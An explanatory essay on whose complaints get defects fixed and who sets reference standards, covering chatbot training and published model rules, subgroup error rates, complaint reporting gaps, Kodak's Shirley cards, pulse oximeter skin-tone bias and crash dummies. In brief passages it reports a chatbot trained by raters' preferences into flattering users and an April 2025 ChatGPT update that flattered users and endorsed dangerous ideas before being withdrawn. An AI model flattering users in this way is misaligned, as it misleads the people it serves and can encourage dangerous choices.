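# Whose complaints get AI defects fixed, and who sets the reference standards

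## What has to happen before a complaint becomes a fix?

AI systems that answer questions, screen job applicants, score loan applications and match faces in photographs get things wrong. People complain, and the makers fix some of the problems and leave others. A defect is a behaviour that some party says the maker should fix. Whether the maker agrees depends partly on its reference standard, which is the image, dataset, test group, rating or written rule it uses to tune the product or judge whether it is correct. For Kodak's colour film, the reference standard was for many years a photograph of a white woman. For a chatbot, it is more likely to be a large set of rated answers and a rulebook. If a system fails someone badly but still matches its reference standard perfectly, the maker's tests won't reveal the problem.

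Complaints come from four groups, each with different leverage over the maker. Paying customers, from a single subscriber to a bank with a large contract, can stop paying. Regulators can investigate, fine or ban. Researchers, including journalists and outside testers as well as academics, can measure a problem and publish the result. Affected publics are everyone else the system affects. Some use it for free. Others are affected non-users, who neither use the system nor pay for it but are still harmed by it, such as a job applicant whom screening software wrongly rejects or a patient whose doctor relies on a faulty AI note-taker. The groups are not fully separate, since a researcher may also be a subscriber, and a regulator may act because the public wrote in.

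### Where a chatbot's defaults come from

Most complaints about a chatbot concern its default behaviour, meaning what it does when the user or customer has changed no settings. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns its defaults in stages. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing, which gives it fluency, knowledge and the habits of whoever wrote the text. Then they train it on examples of good answers. Next, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. The second model's score serves as a reward signal, a number used in further training to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Companies also write rules for how the model should behave and test it before release.

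Somebody has chosen a reference standard at every stage, knowingly or not. If the raters enjoy flattery, they score flattering answers highly, and training then rewards the behavior that a user later complains about.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides them into hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. People who are affected by a model but don't use it can override neither. OpenAI says it publishes the rules partly so that people can tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It also released a set of test scenarios for comparing its models with the Spec, and concedes that the two do not fully match. When training has taught a model something contrary to the Spec, OpenAI treats that as a serious bug, and may resolve it by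 changing either the model or the Spec. A complainant can therefore argue that the model breaks a rule or that the rule is wrong. The second is harder to argue, because a model that follows a bad rule will pass every test based on that rule.

### How an average hides a defect

Suppose a company tests a program on 1,000 people. Fifty of them belong to a group for whom it fails 35% of the time, and for the other 950 it fails 1% of the time. The overall error rate is

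0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.7%

which sounds fine, and a manager with a 3% target would release the product. Yet roughly 17 or 18 of the 27 errors fall on those fifty people. Now rebuild the test set so that the same group makes up a quarter of it:

0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 1% = 9.5%

The program is the same in both calculations, and changing only the reference standard changed whether it counted as defective.

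A test set that mirrors the population can still hide a defect. If the group is 5% of the population, then 2.7% is an accurate average error rate, but it doesn't show how often the software fails for that group. Subgroup error, the error rate for one group alone, exposes the defect. Outside researchers measured it in 2018 and found that commercial face-classification software failed far more often on darker-skinned women.

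But before anyone can calculate subgroup error, somebody has to suspect which group to look at. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, clinicians noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and discussed it as a side effect among vaccinated people in general. Researchers only later split the reports that had been accumulating in the US vaccine side-effect database by age and sex, and found that the added risk appeared to be limited to younger men.

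### Six steps, and two groups of a thousand

Before a complaint becomes a fix, someone must notice the harm and report it, and the organisation must log the report. Then someone inside must judge it a defect, someone must repair it, and someone must check that the repair worked. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar funnel for public databases of AI incidents, and warns that biases at successive stages multiply. To illustrate, suppose two groups each suffer 1,000 harms from the same system.

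| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of harms noticed | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of noticed harms reported | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of reports logged | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Complaints on file | 360 | 20 |

Group A is twice as likely as group B to notice a harm, five times as likely to report one it has noticed, and 1.8 times as likely to have its report logged. Together, these differences make a harm to group A 18 times as likely to be logged. An engineer reading the log would reasonably start with group A's problem, even without any prejudice against group B.

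The numbers are made up, but the gaps are plausible. Noticing a defect is hard, for example, when someone whom an algorithm turns down for a loan can't see who else was refused. The incident-monitoring framework describes a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

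The best measurements are of reporting, and they come from city governments, whose complaint lines have run for years. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, analysed over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 to city departments in Chicago. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems at three times the rate of residents of Queens. Within New York, reporting rose with income, the share of college graduates and the white share of the population. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017), which examined heating and hot-water complaints, also found that among buildings in similar physical condition, the neighbourhoods that complained more than expected had higher rents and incomes.

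A feedback channel is any route by which a complaint or rating can reach people able to change the system. Chatbots have one in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but people rarely use them. Over nine weeks, 372 users of a chat tool for programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). In a survey of 526 people about ChatGPT's buttons, in *Constraining Participation* (2024), the most common reason for never submitting feedback was not knowing that the option existed, at 35%. *FLARE-AI* (2026) found that AI researchers, too, were often unaware of where to report flaws.

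The categories on a feedback form affect how a complaint is logged. In the AI products that *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) examines, feedback forms always offered categories for output quality, such as relevance or accuracy. They only sometimes offered one for harm, bias or offensive content, and it could sit below the top level of the menu or in a separate "Report" function that users might not know to look for. A person with a complaint about bias may well tick "inaccurate", and the company will then count the complaint as an accuracy problem.

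A developer can partly correct for all this afterwards. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) divide a group's share of the reports by its share of the population. If this ratio passes a threshold β, and the group reports each harm at most b times as readily as the population as a whole, then the group's relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the average rate) is at least β/b. For example, if a group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and it reports each harm at most 25% more readily than the population as a whole, it suffers harm at no less than 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate.

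In the invented case, where the two groups are equal in size, group A supplies 360 of the 380 complaints, or 95%, which is 1.89 times its share of the population. Taken at face value, this suggests that group A faces nearly twice the average risk. But group A also files 0.36 complaints per harm against an average of 0.19, again a factor of 1.89. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 1, so group A's risk is only average. This correction requires knowing b, which the complaints alone don't reveal, because a group that files few complaints may have few problems or may rarely report them.

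Liu and his co-authors found a way round this for cities. The first report of a fallen tree proves that it is down, and the number of further reports before a crew deals with it shows how readily people in that area report. If reports arrive at a steady average rate λ, the expected wait for the first one is 1/λ. The method needs several witnesses to the same event, and a conversation with a chatbot usually has only one.

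### Inside the company

Once a complaint is on file, people who did not suffer the harm decide whether it leads to a fix. The clearest evidence is old and concerns ordinary software. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2010) studied bug reports for Windows Vista and Windows 7 and found that Microsoft was more likely to fix a bug if the person reporting it had a better reputation. Some of the 358 Microsoft employees they surveyed also mentioned the reporter's seniority and interpersonal skills. This preference may be partly deserved, since people with a good record probably write better reports. But it still puts nearly every member of the public at a disadvantage, because they have no record.

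A reply to a complaint may also satisfy one customer without changing the default for everyone else. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics who analysed the complaints together found worrying trends, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from the accumulated complaints.

Engineers need to check that a fix worked. At Microsoft, they sometimes had to reopen bugs they had marked as fixed, often enough that Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2012) devoted a separate study to them, *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened*. With AI systems, only a test on the group that complained can show whether the complaint worked, because the overall error rate can fall while that group's stays the same. If engineers halved the majority's error rate from 1% to 0.5%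 in the earlier example, the overall rate would fall from 2.7% to 2.2% and the company could announce an improvement, but the minority's would still be 35%.

### Leaving and complaining

The political economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what dissatisfied people can do in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). An organisation loses money or members when people leave, and learns what is wrong when they complain. Hirschman thought exit and voice often strengthened each other, as in a boycott, where people leave and say why.

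People affected by an AI system they don't use have no exit. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software has no subscription to cancel, since the employer chose the software, and could avoid the system only by not applying for jobs. These people also have little voice, because the feedback buttons are inside a product they never open.

Some theorists hold that people have power only if they can leave easily, which would leave affected non-users with none. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, disagrees, arguing that people who find it hard to leave have a reason to organise and speak up together. He gets some support from *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), a study of 4 million tweets to or about US airlines. According to the Rotman School of Management's summary of the research, the same drop in punctuality produced about 50% more complaints where the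 airline dominated the passenger's local market, so people with fewer alternatives did complain more. Airlines also replied more often in those markets. But they also replied more often when the passenger mentioned the loyalty programme, which suggests they were trying to protect future sales, and affected non-users have no future sales to offer.

Complaints can lead to change without financial pressure, at least in small settings. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, 2026) followed 316 Reddit communities run by volunteer moderators. Its model compares otherwise similar communities over periods averaging 37 days. A community with 0.10 negative mentions of moderators a day had a 22% chance of changing a rule or a moderator, compared with 38% for a community with 1.23 a day. The chance was almost the same whether no active users left (32%) or 2.2% did (33%). These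 results may not apply to AI companies, because companies that sell subscriptions, unlike volunteer moderators, lose revenue when users leave.

### Three things "representative" can mean

Companies tend to describe their feedback as representative and critics tend to deny it, but the two sides often mean different things by the word. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) recounts how the term has long been contested in both politics and statistics. Whether complaints about AI are representative involves three separate questions.

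One condition is that the people affected have a way to complain. Only ChatGPT's users can click its thumbs buttons, so non-users affected by it can't complain that way.

Developers who listen to everyone who wrote in still have to decide how much weight each complaint carries. In the invented case, a developer who treats all 380 complaints alike gives group A eighteen times as much say as group B. A developer who knows about the reporting gap could give more weight to each of group B's 20 complaints.

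The last question is whose input leads to change. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected volunteers' reports of YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. Non-English speakers were worst affected, as Dai, Raji and colleagues recount. Mozilla's analysis gave statistical weight to the experience of people outside the usual channels, but YouTube responded with public statements and never disclosed whether it had altered the algorithm.

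### Before is not because

A fix that follows a complaint may have other causes. The company may already have planned it, a newer model may have brought general improvements, or a lawyer's letter may have arrived the same week. Smith and Hill acknowledge this problem in their own data. A serious quarrel could produce both the complaints and the rule change, or an unpopular rule change could set off the complaints. Complaints were associated with rule changes in the following period, which suggests that the complaints came first but does not rule out a common cause. Their count of rule changes also includes any that moderators made to crack down on critics, which would not be fixes.

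Better evidence that a complaint led to a fix would be an internal record, dated before the change, that links the complaint to the decision. Without one, a repair that addresses the exact behaviour and group in the complaint is stronger evidence than a general upgrade. Comparisons help most. The fix is unlikely to be a coincidence if the company repairs the defects people complained about but leaves similar ones alone, or if competitors with the same defect and no complaints do not improve over the same months.

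A company's own explanation of why it fixed a defect is some evidence, but the company has reasons to slant it, since thanking users for feedback is better publicity than crediting a threatened lawsuit. One of the clearest public cases of complaints leading to a fix came in April 2025, when users complained that a ChatGPT update flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week after release.

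## Who got Kodak to change its film?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in about a week, but Eastman Kodak, the American company that dominated colour photography for much of the twentieth century, took decades to sell a film that rendered dark skin well. In the usual account, Black parents' complaints about their children's school photographs changed nothing, and Kodak improved its film only after chocolate and furniture companies complained about their advertisements. Nearly every retelling relies on Lorna Roth, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, who interviewed Kodak staff. The outline is probably right, but it rests on what a few people remembered decades later, and the retellings make the story neater than the evidence supports.

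### How a lab used a Shirley card

In the early 1950s Kodak sold almost all the colour film used in the United States and printed the pictures as well. According to NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014), the US government moved to break up this monopoly in 1954, and Kodak agreed to stop including the cost of printing in the price of film, which let small independent labs compete for the printing. Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo technology division, told NPR that the company designed the compact printer these labs needed and sent them a kit for setting it up. The kit contained a colour print of a studio model, Shirley Page, and negatives of the same picture.

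A technician printed the negative on the lab's own machine and compared the result with Kodak's print. If the colours differed, the technician adjusted the printer's filters until they matched, then printed customers' photographs at those settings, as Wessling explains in *The “Shirley Card” Legacy*. Kodak replaced the model from time to time, but technicians still called each new one Shirley. For decades every Shirley was white, and the card often carried the word "normal".

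The card did its narrow job of making a lab in Ohio print like a lab at Kodak. But Wessling points out that the procedure didn't account for differences between customers' negatives in lighting and in who was in the picture. A careful printer could correct each photograph separately, as one Bristol studio did for artists without using Shirley cards. But one-hour photo labs sold speed and low prices, and according to the 99% Invisible podcast episode *Shirley Cards*, most of them didn't adjust the machine for anyone. They therefore printed photographs of people with darker skin using default settings chosen for pale skin.

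### Film, exposure and paper

Some detail was lost before the negative reached the lab, so better printing could not have fixed every picture. Dynamic range is the span from the darkest to the brightest tone in which a photograph still shows detail. Suppose film and paper together can hold a range of 15 to 1, and two children sit side by side for a school portrait. A white shirt reflects 80% of the light, the pale child's face 40% and the dark child's face 8%. The side of the dark child's face turned away from the lamp gets only a quarter as much light, so it looks as if it reflects 2%.

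If the photographer exposes for the shirt, everything below 80/15, or about 5%, turns black, including half of the dark-skinned child's face. Exposing for that child instead turns everything above 2 × 15, or 30%, white, including the pale child's face. These numbers are invented, but the result matches what people described. A portrait of the dark-skinned child alone, in a dark jacket, spans only about 4 to 1 and comes out fine.

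The chemistry of the emulsion, the film's light-sensitive coating, also mattered because it determines how strongly the film responds to each colour, and so how well it distinguishes shades of brown. Henning (2024), in *Photography's Other Sensitivities*, recounts the film scholar Brian Winston's 1985 argument that Kodak's chemists in the 1930s set out to make white skin look more pleasing than it does in life. Winston took the idea of "pleasing flesh tones" from a 1939 industry publication, which is written evidence from the period of what the industry was aiming for. Henning accepts that the bias was real but thinks it explains only part of the outcome, since chemists struggled to control some tendencies of photographic materials. For example, early emulsions responded strongly to blue light and poorly to yellow and red until manufacturers added dyes to correct them.

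In *White skin bias in old stock film*, a discussion on the photography forum Photrio, several photographers reject the charge of bias and blame bad exposure and careless printing. One argues that negative film probably recorded both light and dark faces well enough, and that the paper lost the detail because it has a narrower range. That may be true of many prints. But two London photographers, Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin, tested old stock and concluded that the film itself could not handle such a range of exposure. A family collecting its prints from the chemist could not tell whether the film or the printing was at fault.

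### Parents, chocolate and furniture

Roth describes the complaints in *A Matter of Skin* (2016), an article in the Brazilian photography magazine Revista ZUM. In the 1950s, Kodak had a contract for school graduation photographs in Rochester, New York, its home city. When dark- and light-skinned children appeared in the same photograph, the darker faces lost their features and the lighter ones were overexposed. Children photographed alone looked much better because the photographer knew how to compensate. Parents complained and asked for film with a wider range. Roth writes that people at Kodak discussed the complaints, but that the company made its colour adjustments for other reasons.

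Those other complaints came in the mid-1960s and 1970s from two of Kodak's biggest professional accounts. A chocolate company could not get advertising pictures that showed the difference between dark, bittersweet and milk chocolate. Furniture manufacturers found that stains and wood grains came out wrong, and that readers of their advertisements could not tell one wood from another. Kodak executives told Roth that these complaints prompted Kodak to widen the range of browns.

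Roth also reports commercial motives unrelated to either complaint. Kodak wanted to break into the Japanese market, where its rival Fuji had a monopoly, and to sell more film around the world. The Rochester laboratory that Richard Wien managed produced two new films. Kodak developed the first, Vericolor III, in the early 1980s for wedding photographers, who had to get a white gown and a black tuxedo into the same picture. The second was Gold Max, a consumer film of the 1990s, which Wien described in 1997 as able "to photograph the details of a dark horse in low light". Roth suspects that "dark horse" was code for dark-skinned people.

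Most people with bad photographs never complained. Rosie Cima notes on the website Priceonomics that photographers tended to blame their own technique. They added light, and film schools taught students to rub Vaseline on dark skin to make it reflect more. The photographer Syreeta McFadden knew from childhood that something was wrong with pictures of her, but according to Roth, McFadden was afraid to say so openly because she had no evidence beyond her own experience. McFadden described the problem in a 2014 BuzzFeed essay, after Roth had published her findings.

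### What the witnesses remembered

Roth first published the chocolate story in 2009, in the *Canadian Journal of Communication*. Her main source was Earl Kage, a former manager of Kodak's research studios. Mueller quotes him at length in *History Of How Film & Camera Tech Evolved*. Kage recalled "some interesting observations from chocolate manufacturers" and named the firm as "Whitman's chocolate or whatever the names were". He said that his department tried some modifications and got fat eating the chocolate it had photographed. He did not mention a threat to leave, and in that passage he did not say whether the modifications worked.

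Kage was in a good position to know. In a 1967 advertisement in the trade magazine Business Screen, Kodak introduced him as the man who test-shot its experimental films, and said its scientists might alter the dyes or the processing after seeing his results. Kodak also promised professional film-makers "a direct line" to the company through its engineers, but no account describes anything similar for parents.

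Kathy Connor, whom Priceonomics calls a Kodak executive, is the source for the furniture complaint. She told Roth that Kodak developed a film with better browns only when its professional accounts applied economic pressure. Kage remembered no pressure from Black customers except from the parents of graduating pupils. He said nobody in those years had treated Black skin as "a serious problem that I knew of".

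Other Kodak employees remember things differently. Jim Lyon, who joined the company in the 1970s, told NPR that he began using Black models heavily in film tests because he wanted a film that reproduced everyone's skin properly, and that the practice caught on quickly. On Photrio, a contributor who signs as PE and says he worked in Kodak research recalls a number of African American technical staff in the 1960s and 1970s, and test photographs with up to three skin types. He says one of them, his own technician, pointed out a problem that the team was already working on. If these memories are accurate, some of the pressure for better film came from inside the laboratory, and Kage may not have known about it. But Lyon and PE were also speaking decades later, and former employees have some reason to remember their company kindly.

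A letter from the chocolate company, or minutes of a meeting about it, would resolve much of the uncertainty about who got Kodak to change its film. Roth's 2016 article cites neither, and neither do the best-known retellings. The University of Rochester holds Kodak's corporate papers, including correspondence and minutes, so such evidence may exist.

The timing leaves room for doubt about whether corporate complaints led Kodak to change its film. By Roth's dates, at least several years separate the first of these complaints from Vericolor III, and Kodak aimed that film at weddings. One photographer also objected, in a comment under Mueller's article, that every film manufacturer would like to sell a wider dynamic range. The chocolate and furniture companies very likely helped make the work a higher priority for Kodak, but it is much harder to show that Kodak would not have done it without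 them.

### How the story grew

Retellings mostly leave out these doubts. Lewis (2019), in *The Racial Bias Built Into Photography*, writes that the two industries "forced Kodak's hand". She also quotes Kage without the words "that I knew of", which turns one manager's recollection into a claim about the whole company. Ramirez (2020), in *How 20th Century Camera Film Captured a Snapshot of American Bias*, writes that Kodak dismissed the mothers' complaints until the corporations protested. In the 99% Invisible version, Kodak changed its film because it was about to lose both clients. Roth (2016) writes that the clients' complaints catalysed the decision, but doesn't mention any threat of losing them.

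If the clients threatened to leave, the case is about what Hirschman calls exit. If they only made "observations", complaining, which he calls voice, was enough to move Kodak, provided it came from a large account.

The accounts also differ on smaller details. Priceonomics mentions two chocolate firms, while Roth mentions one, and it links the dark horse line to Kodacolor VR-G, a 1986 film, rather than to Gold Max. Kodak was openly courting Black customers by then. An advertisement by Kodak (1987) that names VR-G celebrates Black history as "a vibrant story to be continued". Roth dates the first Shirley card to the 1940s, while DeMoulin dates it to the mid-1950s. DeMoulin's date is more convincing for the printer kit, because he supervised its development and Kodak had little need to send calibration kits to independent labs before the 1954 settlement. Kodak may have used similar test pictures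 in its own labs earlier.

### What better browns left alone

Even on a cautious reading, Kodak knew about the parents' complaint for years before it sold a film that dealt with the problem. In the meantime, advertisers with a similar problem got its attention. They bought film in bulk, whereas parents bought a few prints at a time.

The parents' families benefited from the advertisers' complaint because the two defects overlapped. A film that separates milk chocolate from dark chocolate will also show more of the shading in a brown face. Nobody had to intend this benefit, and it covered only the problems the two groups shared. Chocolate makers had no reason to care who appeared on a Shirley card, and the card changed much later than the film.

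In 1995 a dealer in industrial machinery told Roth about a Kodak photo-processing lab he had bought. Whatever settings he tried, dark skin came out muddy or ashen, and Kodak's manuals did not mention that skin tones might vary. Although he was a paying customer and new film was available, he still had the old reference standard. Errors on darker skin turned up again in face-classification software and in pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen.

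According to Roth, Kodak produced reference cards with a Black, a white and an Asian woman in 1996 and 1997, although Lewis reproduces one dated 1995. Roth observes that all three women had rather pale complexions. The cards were slow to circulate, probably because technicians were used to their single Shirley. Digital photography was also already starting to replace the labs that needed the cards.

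## What moved the standards for oximeters, crash dummies and kidney tests?

Kodak could change its film and its Shirley cards without anyone else's agreement. For medical devices and cars, regulators and standards bodies decide how companies should test their products and what counts as a pass. For kidney tests, doctors' own organisations recommend the formula. Anyone who thinks one of these reference standards is wrong has to persuade the body that sets it. That took about four years from the first successful local campaign for kidney tests, and nearly forty years from the first published warning for oximeters.

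### How an oximeter gets its number

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs more infrared light and lets more red light through than haemoglobin without oxygen, according to *Review of Pulse Oximeters and Factors that can Impact their Accuracy* (2022), by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator. A processor converts the ratio of red to infrared light into a percentage.

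Skin colour can make that conversion inaccurate. Manufacturers derive it from calibration data, which pair the light ratios from volunteers' fingers with the true saturation of their blood. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some wavelengths of light more than others, so a conversion that works for pale fingers may be wrong for dark ones. Tobin and Jubran (2022), in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, blame the errors on calibration data that came largely from white people. This is an inference, because manufacturers keep their algorithms secret.

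An oximeter reading that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, because a doctor who trusts it may withhold treatment from a patient who is short of oxygen.

### Three decades of warnings

*Undiagnosed and Undertreated* recounts a 1987 study that found oximeters less accurate on patients with darker skin. In 1990 Jubran and Tobin, who treated patients on ventilators, reported that the devices were almost two and a half times less accurate in Black patients. Keeping the reading at 92% ensured a safe level of oxygen in 91.7% of their white patients but only half of their Black patients.

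Tobin and Jubran recommended that manufacturers collect data from Black patients and build better calibration algorithms. Thirty-one years later, they wrote that they knew of no manufacturer that had tried. A company could have adjusted its secret algorithm without telling them, but it would have had good commercial reasons to advertise the improvement.

Patients could add little pressure because most never got past the first step in complaining, which is noticing the defect. Someone whose oximeter shows 95% when the true figure is 87% can discover the error only if a doctor also takes blood from an artery, a painful procedure that oximeters are meant to avoid. The FDA's database of medical device problems received 11,713 reports about oximeters between January 2000 and August 2022, and the FDA counted 99 that related to inaccurate readings.

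The pandemic changed that, because doctors were using oximeter readings to help decide who got a hospital bed. In August 2020 the anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas published an essay in the *Boston Review* on how the device encodes racial bias. Doctors at the University of Michigan cited it that December in a short study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They searched hospital records for patients who had an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test within ten minutes of each other, and looked at readings of 92% to 96%, which seem acceptable. The blood test showed a true saturation below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6% of those from white patients (99 of 2,778). In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

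The study used recorded race as a crude stand-in for skin colour. Its second set of records dated from 2014 and 2015, so anyone with access to them could have found the gap five years sooner by splitting the readings by race.

The FDA issued a safety warning in February 2021, about two months after the study came out. Britain's health secretary, Sajid Javid, took up the problem that November and said he would work with his American counterpart on new international standards. The study's finding was essentially the same as the one from 1990. The number of patients, the prominence of the journal and the timing were different, and there is no good way to tell which of these mattered most.

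### A pass mark that pools everyone

Before 2020, the FDA had already asked companies to test oximeters on people with dark skin. Its *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommended a trial on at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented", a term it did not define. The FDA later acknowledged that the 15% came from census figures on race, not data on skin tone.

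In these trials, volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while technicians compare each oximeter reading with a blood sample taken at the same moment. The measure of accuracy is the root mean square of the differences, abbreviated Arms:

Arms = √[ sum of (device reading − blood measurement)² ÷ number of paired readings ]

The 2013 limit for an ordinary finger clip was an Arms of 3, which means that roughly 68% of readings fall within 3 percentage points of the true value.

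Suppose a trial produces 24 paired readings. Eighteen come from people with light or medium skin and are off by 1 point each. The other six come from people with dark skin and are off by 4 points each.

√[ (18 × 1² + 6 × 4²) ÷ 24 ] = √4.75 = 2.18

The device passes comfortably, although its Arms for people with dark skin alone is 4. The rule was even looser for the smallest trial the FDA recommended, which had ten volunteers. If each volunteer supplies the same number of readings and eight of them have errors of 1 point, the other two can have errors of 6.4 points and the device still passes. Squaring the errors also discards their direction, so a falsely reassuring reading that is 4 points too high counts the same as a falsely alarming one that is 4 points too low.

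After two expert panels and a discussion paper, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (draft, 7 January 2025) proposed a much harder test. It recommends at least 150 volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone bands: light, medium and dark. Testers would assign the bands by comparing each volunteer's forehead with the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin tones. They would also measure skin colour with an instrument to get a number called the individual typology angle (ITA), which is lower for darker skin.

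Under the draft, Arms must still be below 3, but the company must also show that the average error, or bias, is similar across groups. The gap in bias between any two skin-tone bands must be under 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and under 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. A similar limit applies to the difference in bias across 100 points of ITA. If all the errors in the example of 24 readings are upwards, the bias is 1 point for one group and 4 for the other. That 3-point gap would fail in the upper range but might pass in the lower one.

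### 150 volunteers or 24

More than 50 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, and Al-Faruque (2025) summarises the main objections in *Stakeholders*. AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), two industry lobby groups, called the figure of 150 arbitrary. They warned that testing laboratories could not handle so many large trials and that hospitals might run short of oximeters, especially for newborns. Medtronic, a large manufacturer, wanted the FDA to wait for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards for medical devices and, more recently, AI. ISO was revising its oximeter standard and planned to recommend 24 volunteers.

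Some researchers with no oximeters to sell shared the industry's worries about expensive tests. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reproduces an article from the medical journal JAMA by Michael Lipnick, whose laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco tests oximeters, and his colleagues. They agreed that ten volunteers were too few, but argued against a fixed 150 because the right number depends on how variable each device is. They also warned that perhaps only one or two manufacturers could soon afford such trials, which could push prices up and drive cheaper devices off the market. They preferred a trial that starts smaller and grows if the results are unclear.

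They also thought the draft was too weak in places. Only half of the darkest quarter of volunteers must have skin that an instrument measures as dark, so a trial could qualify with such people making up only 12.5% of its volunteers. Companies may also still warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and gives a cleaner signal than a sick patient's cold fingers would.

Other commenters wanted more protection for patients. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, asked for labels that state outright when a device has performed worse on some skin tones. A comment from the consumer group Public Citizen, *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), cited a review that had found fifteen studies of low oxygen that oximeters missed.

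*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) put 34 common oximeters through the same laboratory trial, which made clearer how much the choice between the FDA's rule and ISO's matters. The study used groups of 24 healthy adults, at least a quarter of them with dark skin, and scored the results under two existing rules and two expected ones.

| Rule | What a device had to achieve | Passed, out of 34 |
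|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | Arms of 4 or less | 28 |
| FDA, 2013 | Arms of 3 or less | 22 |
| ISO, expected | New limits on Arms and on the gap between skin tones | 21 |
| FDA, expected | Stricter limits on both | 1 |

An engineer could therefore describe the same 34 products as mostly fine or almost all defective. The 33 that failed under the FDA's draft are not necessarily dangerous, because the draft requires a company to demonstrate each result with statistical confidence, which is hard with 24 people. More devices passed when the researchers used larger groups, which is as much an argument for large trials as against the FDA's limits. Eighteen devices could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the researchers included, so a mediocre product might pass a small trial by luck.

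The study also found that only eleven of the 34 devices read higher on dark skin than on light skin over the full range of saturation. An earlier review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, found overestimates on darker skin in 30 of 44 studies, often small ones. Lipnick and his colleagues say nobody yet knows why pigment affects only some oximeters. Since many devices don't have the problem, it can't be an inevitable result of shining light through skin, and a buyer could in principle choose a better device.

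Tests on healthy volunteers may understate the problem, however. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five cheap models that England's National Health Service had given to COVID patients for home use, taking readings from 903 people in intensive care. All five models read higher on darker skin, by only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average. But the NHS had told patients to seek help at 94% or below, and a small error near that threshold can affect whether a patient does so. Among patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings on lighter skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6% to 62.2% on darker skin. Neither average bias nor root-mean-square error (Arms) adequately showed this difference. Some of these models might therefore meet the FDA's proposed limit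 on bias and still miss low saturation far more often in darker-skinned patients.

### ISO finishes first

ISO published its new edition in April 2026, thirty-six years after Jubran and Tobin asked for better data. The foreword to *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) lists a larger and more diverse group of volunteers, a lower maximum Arms and a requirement that companies measure whether bias differs between skin tones.

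The FDA has not yet finalized its new oximeter guidance. It had planned to publish the draft in fiscal 2024 but missed that date, the trade news site MedTech Dive reported. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency listed the final version among its second-tier priorities for the next twelve months, which it will publish if resources permit. Such a wait is not unusual, since the FDA's 2013 oximeter guidance first appeared as a draft in July 2007. Even the final version would be a recommendation rather than a binding rule, although a company that ignored it could expect difficult questions when it applied to sell a new device.

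By July 2026 both Philips and Medtronic had won FDA clearance for updated oximeters, according to MedTech Dive. Philips reported an Arms of 1.6 and a difference of less than half a point between light and dark skin, and Medtronic said its product did better than the draft recommends. These are the companies' own results, and independent laboratories often get worse ones. Philips says it started work after questions were raised during the pandemic and before the FDA issued the draft. If so, research and publicity led at least one large company to act without a rule.

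### The dummy from 1978

In car safety, the reference standard is a crash dummy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, crashes cars carrying dummies fitted with sensors and uses the results to award star ratings. The standard adult dummy dates from 1978 and represents a man 5 feet 9 inches tall who weighs 171 pounds. Engineers adjust seat belts, airbags and seats until the forces on the dummy are low enough. A design that protects this dummy may not protect someone with a different pelvis, neck or sitting position.

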